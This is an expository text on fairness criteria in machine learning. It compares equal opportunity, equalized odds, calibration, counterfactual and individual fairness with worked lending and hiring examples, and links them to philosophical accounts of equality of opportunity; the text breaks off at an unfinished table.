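Kusner and colleagues suggested that experimenters can change the perception of race, for example by sending employers identical résumés with different names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference, and point out that such studies could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not agree on what they perceive as race. An experiment can still show that employers respond to certain names without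 settling what race is, although the names may also suggest other things, such as social class.

The reply works best for a human decision-maker. Software that never reads A always passes such a test, as in the first row of the table. To test the software's use of savings as well, we would have to imagine that employers, teachers and landlords had perceived the applicant differently all her life, which is nearly as vague as imagining her with a different race. Path-specific fairness does not solve this problem either. It still starts by switching race between Black and white at the top of a causal diagram, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out.

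Bynum and colleagues avoid changing the protected attribute by using backtracking counterfactuals, which keep all the equations of the causal model and imagine different background conditions. For a refused applicant, they ask what could have led to her approval as a member of her actual group.

In Bynum and colleagues' example, an employer makes offers to everyone in the majority group but only to qualified applicants in the minority. Suppose qualifications in both groups follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and applicants above 0 are qualified. If each applicant's qualifications were drawn again from this distribution, the draws that led to an offer would average 0.8 for minority applicants and 0 for majority applicants. The employer fails the criterion Bynum and colleagues propose, which requires the qualifications that go with each outcome to have the same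 distribution for every applicant as for the population. They also measure how far each applicant's actual qualifications are from those that would have changed the outcome.

The method avoids the objection to changing someone's race, but it requires judgments about which characteristics a person could have changed and which of those represent her opportunities. It also still needs a causal model. In a simulation where one qualification was more common in one age group than in the other, no predictor met the criterion, not even a random one. When Bynum and colleagues counted LSAT scores among a student's opportunities in the law school data, four predictors all failed, including a random one and a counterfactually fair one.

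Bynum and colleagues conclude from the simulation that someone would have to change the process that produced the imbalance. That may be true, but it gives little guidance to a bank choosing between two models. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), which introduced the formal method, presents it as a complement to interventions, not a replacement. The method can show a refused applicant what she would have needed for approval, and whether people in the other group needed less, but not whether the bank would have approved her if she had belonged to that group.

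## What does equal opportunity require?

The criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed requires only records of people's groups, predictions and outcomes, so outsiders can test a secret commercial score without knowing which features it uses.

### The two definitions

Let Y = 1 stand for the outcome that gives someone a claim to a positive decision, such as repaying a loan. A predictor satisfies equal opportunity if the true positive rate is the same in both groups:

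P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with Y = 0, so the false positive rates must match as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

The bank in the first loan example approved 90% of repayers in group 0 but only 75% in group 1, so it violates both equal opportunity and equalized odds. It approved 25% of defaulters in each group. If it approved nine more of the 60 repayers in group 1, it would satisfy both criteria. If doing so meant also approving ten more of the 40 defaulters in that group, it would satisfy equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because defaulters in group 1 would be twice as likely to get a loan as those in group 0.

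A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity. If Ŷ = Y for everyone, the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 0% in every group, whatever the base rates. Hardt and colleagues consider this a major advantage over demographic parity, and their criterion is generally easier to meet with a more accurate model. But a model can also meet it without being accurate. For example, a bank can meet it by refusing every applicant or by approving each one at random with the same probability.

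### One threshold for each group

A bank that already has a score can meet either criterion by changing how it turns scores into decisions, without retraining its model. This is called post-processing. Each threshold gives a group one true positive rate and one false positive rate. Plotting these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, produces the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As the bank lowers the threshold, it moves up and to the right along the curve, approving more repayers and more defaulters. A higher curve means the score separates repayers from defaulters better.

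Here are some points on two invented curves:

| Approve from a score of | Group 0: false positive rate | Group 0: true positive rate | Group 1: false positive rate | Group 1: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 10% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 650 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 600 | 50% | 95% | 40% | 80% |

With a threshold of 650 for everyone, the bank approves 80% of repayers in group 0 and 60% in group 1. Lowering group 1's threshold to 600 raises that group's approval rate among repayers to 80%, which satisfies equal opportunity. Other shared rates would also satisfy it. Each rate determines a threshold for each group, so the bank can search for the most profitable rate.

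Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the graph. Group 1's curve is below group 0's except at the two corners, where the bank approves nobody or everybody, so no other pair of thresholds will work. The bank has to make its decisions in group 0 worse. For instance, it can approve everyone in group 0 with a score of 700 or more and give the rest of the group a one-in-three chance of approval. The true positive rate is then 70% plus a third of the other 30%, or 80%. The false positive rate is 10% plus a third of the other 90%, or 40%. Both match group 1's rates at a threshold of 600.

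Hardt and colleagues call this a randomized threshold. In general, an equalized odds rule can do no better than the lowest of the groups' curves, so every group is limited to the accuracy achievable for the worst-predicted group. In the example, the stricter criterion doesn't benefit group 1, where the bank makes the same decisions as under equal opportunity. In group 0, the bank approves the same number of repayers but twice as many defaulters.

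If the bank has only yes-or-no predictions and no score, it can still randomize. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, describe the method as choosing four probabilities, one for each combination of original prediction and group. A linear program finds the four that equalize the odds with the fewest errors. They also show that if some group labels in the data used for this calculation are wrong, the corrected predictor is still never more biased than the original, provided the mistakes are not too common and are unrelated to the original prediction among people with the same group and outcome. If either condition fails, the correction can make the bias worse. The bank also needs to know each new applicant's true group when it applies the probabilities.

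Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting a finished score can work as well as training a fair model from the start, if the score is the best possible one, meaning the true probability that Y = 1 given everything on file. Once the bank knows this score and the applicant's group, her other features don't help predict Y any further. So for any fair rule that uses those features, there is another with the same error rates that uses only the score and the group.

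The correction can do badly when it starts from a less informative predictor. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) gives a case where the most accurate yes-or-no predictor returns a person's group. Equalizing its odds leaves a constant prediction, although a different feature would have given an accurate predictor with equal odds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for such failures in practice. They trained 11,000 models on US census and medical spending data, many of them with more elaborate fairness methods, and picked the most accurate underlying score without regard to fairness. With group thresholds, this score matched or beat the other methods at every level of equalized odds violation. Hardt helped invent the method, and the data were all tables, not images or text, but the result suggests that a bank should start with the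 most accurate score it can get.

### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, produced by the US credit-reporting agency TransUnion and covering Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people. They counted a person as a defaulter if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers with a given score don't default, which means a bad loan costs about 4.6 times what a good one earns.

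| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, where 82% of people in that group don't default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everyone, where 82% of people overall don't default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, so that equal shares of non-defaulters qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group with a lottery between them, so that equal shares of non-defaulters and equal shares of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
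| Demographic parity | One per group, so that equal shares of all people qualify | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed this. Equal opportunity removed the difference and cost the lender less than a quarter as much profit as demographic parity did. Equalized odds cost over twice as much as equal opportunity because it kept the lender from taking advantage of the scores being most accurate for white people.

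The criteria also change who bears the losses from inaccurate predictions. A race-blind lender that cannot predict who will repay in a small group may refuse nearly everyone in it, and loses little by doing so. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to lower its threshold for that group and accept more defaults. Hardt and colleagues argue that this puts the losses on the party that can reduce them, because a lender, unlike an applicant, can collect better data.

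The profit figures depend on some arbitrary choices, including which defaults to count. At the score where 18% of people default on some account, only about 2% default on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it better shows the difference between the two criteria. *Classification*, a chapter in a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reports that only 174,047 people in the data have both a score and an outcome, of whom 7,906 are Asian and 133,165 white. The researchers had only aggregate statistics, so they could change the thresholds but could not retrain the score. Their cost estimates may therefore be too high, and the textbook leaves the profit figures out.

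### Two worlds with the same statistics

Both criteria depend only on Y, Ŷ and A, so they cannot distinguish between different causes that produce the same statistics. Hardt and colleagues prove this with the two imaginary worlds mentioned earlier, which have these causal graphs:

```
World 1:  ancestry ◄── A ──► Y ──► financial activity
World 2:  A ──► wealth ──► Y
```

In World 1, group membership affects whether people repay, and whether they repay shows in their financial activity. Ancestry is only a stand-in for the group. In World 2, group membership affects wealth, and repayment depends on wealth alone. If we code the two groups as −1 and 1, these are the best scores in each world:

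| | Best score | Best score with equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Financial activity + ancestry | Financial activity |
| World 2 | Wealth | Wealth − A |

Hardt and colleagues choose the probabilities so that Y, A and the two scores have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Suppose a woman in group 1 has a best score of 1.5, which equalized odds lowers to 0.5. In World 1, this removes a bonus she got for her ancestry, and few people would object. In World 2, it subtracts a point for wealth she really has and adds a point for everyone in the other group. That is a kind of affirmative action and needs a separate justification. An auditor with every feature on file could not tell which world the data came from, because the numbers would also fit a single world in which wealth always equals ancestry plus financial activity.

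Hardt and colleagues accept this limit. They recommend treating a violation as a reason to investigate, but not taking either a pass or a failure as proof. This is good advice for an auditor but less useful to a designer deciding whether to apply the correction. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) conclude from a similar analysis of graphs that equalized odds is misleading, and that a fairness criterion should depend on the case and the kind of information the algorithm uses.

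### Biased labels

Equal opportunity assumes that the recorded Y correctly shows who deserves what. This is a problem in Kusner and colleagues' arrests example, where a city predicts crime from arrest records but patrols some neighbourhoods more heavily than others.

Suppose two groups live in separate neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each break the law. The police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily, so they arrest 60 of the lawbreakers there and 20 in the second. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would flag exactly those 80 people. It would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds, as every perfect predictor does. Yet it would flag 60% of the people who broke the law in one group and 20% in the other, and the city would have a reason to send even more police to the first neighbourhood.

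Kusner and colleagues would instead model how enforcement differs between neighbourhoods and base predictions on the background variables. But this requires knowing how likely an offence is to lead to an arrest in each place, which can't be determined from arrest records alone.

The textbook chapter replies that a bad label is a problem for all supervised learning, regardless of the fairness criterion, and that people who cannot agree on an adequate target should perhaps not use supervised learning. This is a reasonable reply, because the city's program would be faulty even if nobody tested it for fairness. But the test can still do harm, because a city whose program passed could cite the result as evidence that the program is fair.

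### Which qualified people get refused?

Equal opportunity doesn't restrict which qualified people a bank refuses, so the bank could meet its target in group 1 by approving nearly all the men who would repay and few of the women. One remedy is to treat every combination of protected attributes, such as race and sex together, as a separate group. But these groups are smaller, which makes their error rates harder to estimate, and people within each group still have no individual guarantee.

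Post-processing with one threshold per group makes the choice of whom to refuse less arbitrary, because it refuses the people with the lowest scores in their group. But if the thresholds are 650 for group 0 and 600 for group 1, an applicant in group 0 with a score of 620 is refused a loan while someone in group 1 with the same score gets one. Whether or not the law allows this, the refused applicant can say that the bank treated her differently because of her group. The randomized thresholds of equalized odds add a complaint within group 0, since an applicant with a score of 690 can be refused at random while one with a score of 500 is approved.

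### The conflict with calibration and predictive parity

Equalized odds compares people with the same actual outcome. Other criteria compare people for whom the bank made the same prediction. Predictive parity requires the share of approved applicants who repay to be the same in every group. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1). Calibration within groups is a similar requirement for scores. For example, if it holds, 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay in each group.

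Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relates the PPV to the error rates. With p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the true positive rate,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a bank that approves no defaulters and one that approves no repayers. Predictive parity therefore conflicts with equalized odds, but not with equal opportunity alone:

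| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Repayers the bank approves | 72 | 54 |
| Defaulters the bank approves | 8 | 6 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 15% |

This bank satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity, but defaulters in group 0 are much more likely to get a loan. Kusner and colleagues discuss a stricter combination, which also requires that refused applicants would default at the same rate in every group. At this bank, 60% of refused applicants would default in one group and 85% in the other. When base rates differ, all three requirements can hold together only if the bank approves every repayer.

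The dispute over COMPAS came from this conflict. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Since the advantaged outcome is not reoffending, this was a complaint about equal opportunity. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that the program satisfied predictive parity, and both were right. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A positive prediction here means high risk, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white ones. Even if the program had caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, predictive parity would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

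Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people with Y = 1, and equal average scores across groups for people with Y = 0. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

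Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals the base rate. The excess in the defaulters' scores, which should have been 0, must then balance the shortfall in the repayers' scores, which should have been 1:

(1 − p) × average score of defaulters = p × average shortfall of repayers

With base rates of 80% and 60%, the repayers' average score falls short of 1 by 0.25 times the defaulters' average score in one group and 0.67 times in the other. The two groups can have the same averages only if the shortfall and the defaulters' average are both 0, which means prediction is perfect. Pleiss and colleagues show that it is possible to keep calibration and equalize just one of the averages, but the best way to do so is to replace the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group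 with that group's base rate. They expect most practitioners to object to this randomization in medicine or criminal justice.

How much the conflict matters depends partly on how exact the equality has to be. Suppose a bank has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. It approves 72 repayers and 2 defaulters in group 0, and 54 repayers and 4 defaulters in group 1, so the PPVs are 97% and 93%. If a gap of five percentage points is tolerable, the bank can meet all three conditions. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) finds many such cases, even with moderate differences in base rates. But if the bank's false positive rate were 40% in both groups, the PPVs would be 90% and 77%. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

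*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) avoids the conflict by requiring calibration of the score and equalized odds of the decisions. The more accurate bank above could give everyone it approves a score of 97% in group 0 and 93% in group 1. It could give everyone it refuses a score of 31% in group 0, where 8 of the 26 would repay, and 14% in group 1, where 6 of the 42 would. These scores are calibrated, and a single cut-off of 80% reproduces the bank's decisions. The PPVs still differ, and the method needs data that predict well enough in both groups. When Reich and Vijaykumar applied it to COMPAS, it removed the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

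If a decision-maker must choose between calibration and equal error rates, there are arguments for each. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score means different things in different groups, its users have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning: against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, objects that equalizing false positive rates forces decision-makers to use different thresholds even when the groups' interests give no reason to. The textbook chapter counters that unequal error rates show who bears the burden of mistakes, which often falls on groups that are already disadvantaged. It adds that ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores anyway, at least if the features reveal group membership, so requiring calibration would change little in practice.

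Kusner and colleagues reject the choice. They argue that if Y differs between groups because A causes it, decisions should not target Y. They would replace it with a target built from variables that A does not cause. If their causal model is right, this new target is independent of A, so its base rates are equal across groups and the conflict disappears for that target, but not for Y. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other repay their loans, a bank that checks its decisions against repayment still cannot equalize every measure.

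## Do equal true positive rates capture equality of opportunity as philosophers mean it?

Philosophers who defend equality of opportunity accept that some people will end up with better jobs than others, but they disagree about which causes of the difference are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* distinguishes two uses of the term. It can mean a rule for selection decisions, such as whom to hire, or a state of a whole society in which class or race doesn't affect how well people do. Requiring equal true positive rates is a rule for selection, so it can at best achieve part of what the term means for a whole society.

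### Three versions of the ideal

Formal equality of opportunity, traditionally called "careers open to talents", requires that anyone be allowed to compete for a position. Most versions also forbid employers from rejecting people because of their race or sex, and a meritocratic version adds that the best-qualified applicant should get the job.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) objects that people's success would still depend heavily on the families they come from. His alternative, fair equality of opportunity, requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their class. No employer can achieve this alone, because it also requires schools that even out class differences. Rawls concedes that talent is as much a matter of luck as class, and that even the willingness to try depends on a fortunate upbringing. He therefore adds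 a principle that allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

Luck egalitarians hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. The philosopher G. A. Cohen points out in *Why Not Socialism* that if we correct only for social background, people's fates still depend on their native talent and their choices. Luck egalitarians want to correct for talent too.

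Suppose a woman applies for an engineering job and doesn't get it. Whether she had an equal opportunity depends on the reason:

| Why she didn't get the job | Formal | Fair (Rawls) | Luck-egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer doesn't hire women | Unequal | Unequal | Unequal |
| Her school taught no physics | Equal | Unequal | Unequal |
| She has little talent for mathematics | Equal | Equal | Unequal |
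| She chose not to study | Equal | Equal | Equal, unless her circumstances explain the choice |

### Roemer's procedure

The last entry is a problem for luck egalitarians, because circumstances affect how hard people try. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, proposes a way to separate the two:

1. Choose an outcome, such as wages, and list the circumstances for which people are not responsible. People with the same circumstances form a type.
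2. Rank each person's effort within her own type. People with the same rank count as having tried equally hard.
3. Choose the policy that makes outcomes as equal as possible between types at each rank.

In Roemer's numerical example, effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. Someone with an effort of 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type, but three-quarters of the advantaged type tried harder. Her equal in the advantaged type is someone also at the top, with an effort of 2.

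Suppose that the types are equally large and a college admits everyone with an effort of at least 1.25. It admits 75% of the advantaged type and almost nobody from the other. If it filled the same number of places by rank within each type, it would admit the top 37.5% of each, with a cut-off of 1.625 for the advantaged type and 0.875 for the other. For a yes-or-no decision, the procedure therefore produces demographic parity between types and gives the places within each type to those who tried hardest.

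In practice, Roemer would rather act earlier. *How to equalize opportunities* (2009) describes a calculation for American men who were at school in the late 1960s, with the mother's education as the only circumstance. Schools then spent about $2,500 a year per pupil. Equalizing opportunities for wages would have meant spending $5,360 on each boy whose mother had less than eight years of education and $1,100 on each boy whose mother had more than twelve. Average wages would also have risen by an estimated 2.6%.

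The procedure counts everything missing from the list of circumstances as effort, including luck, as Roemer admits. A longer list leaves less to count as effort, but a long enough list puts each person in a type of her own, with nobody to compare her with. Roemer leaves the choice of which circumstances to list to politics.

Ranking within types can also seem unfair to individuals. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, imagine two women with three and five years of education and two men with five and seven. If education counts as effort and gender as circumstance, the woman with five years ranks equally with the man with seven, because each has the most education in their group. The man with five years may then get a worse job than the woman with five years, although they have the same education.

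### Statistical criteria as special cases

Heidari and colleagues show that several statistical fairness criteria follow from equality of opportunity once we make assumptions about what people deserve. They define a person's advantage as the benefit she gets from the model's prediction minus the benefit she deserves, given what she is accountable for. In their Rawlsian version, people who deserve the same benefit must have the same chance of each level of advantage, whatever group they belong to.

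Suppose that repayers deserve a loan and defaulters don't, so that the deserved benefit is Y and the actual benefit is Ŷ. A repayer's advantage is then 0 if the bank approves her and −1 if it refuses her. Repayers in both groups have the same chances of each only if the true positive rates are equal. A defaulter's advantage is 1 or 0, so the false positive rates must be equal too. Together these conditions are equalized odds. Other assumptions give other criteria:

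| Criterion | Deserved benefit | Actual benefit | Version of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | Y | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The squared error, (Ŷ − Y)² | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity, for both positive and negative predictions | Ŷ | Y | Luck-egalitarian |

Equal accuracy looks implausible on this reading, because an error counts as a benefit even when it harms the person. The assumptions behind predictive parity suit only unusual cases, such as one Heidari and colleagues describe, in which an online course's software tells students whether they would pass a hard oral exam. Passing is the benefit, failing means waiting a year, and the students are responsible for their predictions because the predictions depend on how they studied.

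Predictive parity also corresponds to Roemer's account less closely than the table suggests. The proof treats the two predictions as two ranks. But if a bank approves 77% of one group and 55% of the other, someone ranked 30% of the way up their own group gets a loan in the first group and is refused in the second. The two predictions match Roemer's ranks only if the approval rates are equal.

Heidari and colleagues use the table to reinterpret the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity. The two criteria make incompatible assumptions about what people deserve, so usually at most one is morally appropriate, and a decision-maker need not regret violating the other. This resolves the conflict if people can agree on what those being judged deserve. In the COMPAS dispute they could not, so the conflict would remain as a moral disagreement.

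### What Y has to mean

Equal opportunity needs only the half of the derivation that concerns people with Y = 1. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which equal opportunity expresses a claim of justice: Y gives people the claim, only people with Y = 1 have it, and a positive decision is worth the same to them in every group. If a loan is worth $1,000 to each repayer, a gap of 15 percentage points in true positive rates costs repayers in the worse-off group $150 each on average. But if one group has no family wealth, a loan may be worth more to its members, and equal rates would not give equal benefits.

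Rawls's ideal needs a further condition, which is that people's circumstances don't affect Y. Suppose that a rich and a poor neighbourhood each have 300 young people with the talent and the will to become engineers. Good schools turn 240 of them into qualified engineers in the rich neighbourhood, and bad schools only 60 in the poor one. All who qualify apply to the same employer, which hires 90% of them from each neighbourhood:

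| | Rich neighbourhood | Poor neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Talented and willing | 300 | 300 |
| Qualified | 240 | 60 |
| Hired | 216 | 54 |
| Share of the qualified who get the job | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the talented and willing who get the job | 72% | 18% |

If Y means being qualified, the employer satisfies equal opportunity even though equally talented people have very different prospects. The same formula would reveal that gap if Y meant being talented and willing, but employers have no records of who is. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites Heidari and colleagues for a moral grounding of equal true positive rates. With the labels employers and banks have, that grounding supports something closer to formal equality of opportunity than to Rawls's version.

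One can reply that the schools are at fault, not the employer. Rawls would probably agree, since his principles apply to a society's basic institutions and not to decisions about particular people. This makes it risky to justify a metric by citing him. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that anyone who builds a fairness metric on Rawls must first defend his conception of justice for the setting in question, and criticizes an earlier proposal for relying on his influence instead.

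Equal true positive rates don't quite capture even formal equality of opportunity. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan imagine a graduate programme whose entrance exam always falls on a minority group's religious holiday. The few members who sit the exam get perfectly accurate results, so equalized odds holds, but most of the group cannot apply. Error rates computed from applicants leave out everyone whom the rules keep from applying.

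Their other case concerns an employer with an accurate aptitude test. Because other employers discriminate against a minority, many of its qualified members are still looking for work. With invented numbers, suppose 90% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are qualified in both groups, and the employer hires all the high scorers:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, out of 100 | 80 | 40 |
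| Qualified high scorers | 72 | 36 |
| Qualified low scorers | 4 | 12 |
| True positive rate | 95% | 75% |

The employer satisfies the formal ideal because it judges everyone by the same relevant evidence. But its true positive rate is 20 points lower for the majority, so qualified people in that group are turned down more often. Equalizing the rates would mean hiring low scorers from the majority or rejecting high scorers from the minority, and the formal ideal gives no reason to do either.

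### Do the individual criteria fit better?

Counterfactual fairness seems closer to Rawls, because it takes account of how people came to be qualified. Castro and colleagues compare it with substantive equality of opportunity, which requires open applications, selection of the most meritorious, and a sufficient chance for everyone to develop the qualifications. They give counterexamples to show that neither implies the other.

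In one example, students are randomly assigned to one of two high schools, and only one of the schools teaches pre-law. A law school that admits people who passed the pre-law course is counterfactually fair with respect to race, because race doesn't affect which school a student attends. But half of the students had no chance to take the course. In another example, an internship requires Spanish. Every applicant could have studied it at school, but many Hispanic applicants learned it at home. The language test denies nobody an opportunity, but it violates counterfactual fairness because some of these applicants would have failed it had they not been Hispanic.

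A defender could repair both cases by adding the high school to the protected attributes and by using the path-specific version, counting the route through the home language as fair. But these repairs require already knowing which disadvantages are unfair, which the ideal was supposed to determine.

Someone could also treat every unchosen characteristic as protected, to get closer to luck egalitarianism. Castro and colleagues reply with the example of a bank that insures business loans by predicting the owners' future decisions. It accepts Frank, who is usually reckless but won't make a bad decision soon, and refuses Rita, who is usually responsible but is about to make one. The bank responds only to their choices, but it favors the person who has chosen worse over the years. This counterexample is weaker, because a bank that also considered their past decisions could avoid the result.

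Suppose the neighbourhood affects everything about the engineers except their talent and will. A counterfactually fair employer then has to hire on those alone. Talented people from both neighbourhoods would have the same prospects, but many of those hired could not yet do the job, so the employer would no longer be selecting the most qualified. Once the schools have failed, no hiring rule can meet both of these demands of substantive equality of opportunity.

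Lipschitz fairness can fit any version of equality of opportunity, depending on the metric. A metric based on current qualifications fits the formal version, one based on talent and willingness fits Rawls's, and one that compares people's ranks within their types fits Roemer's. Dwork and colleagues' adjusted metric for affirmative action resembles the one for Roemer's version, since it treats the strongest members of two groups as similar. But an employer could satisfy Lipschitz fairness under any of these metrics by choosing at random.

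### Never favouring the less qualified

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, propose an individual rule that forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one. They consider a lender that repeatedly chooses among k applicants, one from each of k groups. An applicant's quality is the lender's expected payoff from choosing her. The lender doesn't know this at first and learns only from the loans it makes. With high probability, the following must hold in every round and for every pair of applicants a and b:

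chance of choosing a > chance of choosing b only if quality of a > quality of b

Equally good applicants must therefore have equal chances, even while the lender is still learning. The rule leads to worse choices only because the lender has to learn how good each applicant is. A lender that already knew could obey the rule and still always choose the best applicant, breaking ties by lottery.

In the simplest case, all members of a group look alike to the lender, so it only has to learn each group's average payoff. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each average. Suppose the ranges for three groups are 50 to 60, 58 to 68 and 66 to 76. The third group is clearly better than the first, but the second could be as good as the third or as bad as the first. The lender must not favour the third over the second or the second over the first, so all three must have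 the same chance of being chosen. It can drop a group only when no chain of overlapping ranges connects that group to the best one.

Under the rule, a lender needs a number of rounds proportional to k³ before it can start to do reasonably well, compared with k without the rule. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can do fundamentally better. In their hard case, neighbouring groups' averages may differ by only about 1/k, and detecting such a difference takes about k² loans to a group. The lender must choose all k groups equally often until it detects the difference, so it needs about k³ rounds. Doubling the number of groups makes this phase eight times as long, instead of twice.

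The delay also depends on how applicants' features determine their quality. It grows only polynomially with the number of features if quality is a weighted sum of them, but it can grow exponentially if people repay only when they meet every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree and no past defaults.

The rule protects people in groups the lender knows little about, because the lender cannot reject them merely for being unfamiliar. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to any pool of applicants, requires no group labels and allows several people to be chosen at a time. But quality is still the expected payoff to the lender, so an applicant who is a worse risk because she went to a bad school has no complaint under the rule. The rule therefore makes the meritocratic version of the ideal precise but does not address Rawls's concern.

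*Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) brings the rule closer to Roemer's by comparing candidates by their rank within their own group. Its policy satisfies demographic parity on average, as Roemer's procedure did for the college. An employer who follows it may have to hire a candidate over a better-qualified one from another group, which Joseph and colleagues' rule forbids.

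## When does meeting one criterion mean meeting or breaking another?

Whether two fairness criteria conflict can depend on the similarity metric, the causal model and the way group membership affects the outcome. One small example shows most of the possibilities, and readers can check every criterion in it by counting.

### Eight hundred applicants

Suppose that 400 people from each of two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, apply for a loan. Each group has 100 people at each effort level, U = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Income is X = U + A, so members of group 1 earn one unit more than members of group 0 for the same effort. Applicants repay exactly when their income is at least 4.

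| | Effort 1 | Effort 2 | Effort 3 | Effort 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in group 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (repays) |
| Income in group 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (repays) | 5 (repays) |

Lipschitz fairness needs a metric, and the two obvious candidates here are the difference in income and the difference in effort. People one level apart are at a distance of 1, and two chances of approval can never differ by more than 1, so the condition only constrains people at the same level. Income similarity means that people with the same income have the same chance of a loan, and effort similarity means that people with the same effort do. The bank can work out a person's effort from their income and group.

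Here is how five lending rules do on these criteria. The last approves half the repayers in each group for an irrelevant reason, such as a surname early in the alphabet, and refuses everyone else.

| Approve if | Approved in group 0, group 1 | Income similarity | Effort similarity | Counterfactual fairness | Equal opportunity (true positive rates) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X ≥ 4 | 100, 200 | Yes | No | No | Yes (100%, 100%) | 100% |
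| U ≥ 3 | 200, 200 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (100%, 100%) | 87.5% |
| U ≥ 4 | 100, 100 | No | Yes | Yes | No (100%, 50%) | 87.5% |
| X ≥ 5 | 0, 100 | Yes | No | No | No (0%, 50%) | 75% |
| Repayer with an early surname | 50, 100 | No | No | No | Yes (50%, 50%) | 81.25% |

The rule X ≥ 4 predicts perfectly, but it refuses 100 people in group 0 with an effort of 3 who would have got a loan in group 1. The rule U ≥ 3 is the only one of the five that meets both counterfactual fairness and equal opportunity. It does so by lending to those 100 people, who will default. It also refuses 100 people in group 1 who have the same income.

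The surname rule meets only equal opportunity. If the bank instead used a lottery to give every repayer a 50% chance of a loan, it would make about as many loans and also meet income similarity, because people with the same income would have the same chance.

No rule in the table meets both income similarity and counterfactual fairness. Only a constant rule, which gives everyone the same chance, can meet both. Income similarity requires people with the same income to get the same chance, so the chance can depend only on income. Someone in group 0 with an effort of 1 has an income of 1, and in group 1 she would have had an income of 2. Counterfactual fairness requires her chance to be the same in both cases, so incomes of 1 and 2 must get the same chance. By the same reasoning, efforts of 2, 3 and 4 require the same chance for incomes of 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, so all five incomes must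 get the same chance. Measuring income on a different scale would not help, since people with the same income are at a distance of 0 on any scale.

The conflict disappears if the metric compares effort, because effort similarity and counterfactual fairness then both require an applicant's chance to depend only on her effort. Any rule that meets one therefore meets the other.

### The general relations

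None of the three criteria implies another without further conditions. The table gives a counterexample for each pair and a condition that would rule out such cases. It assumes that the causal model determines each person's counterfactual exactly, and that counterfactually fair rules use only the background variables.

| A rule can meet | And break | As in | But not if |
|---|---|---|---|
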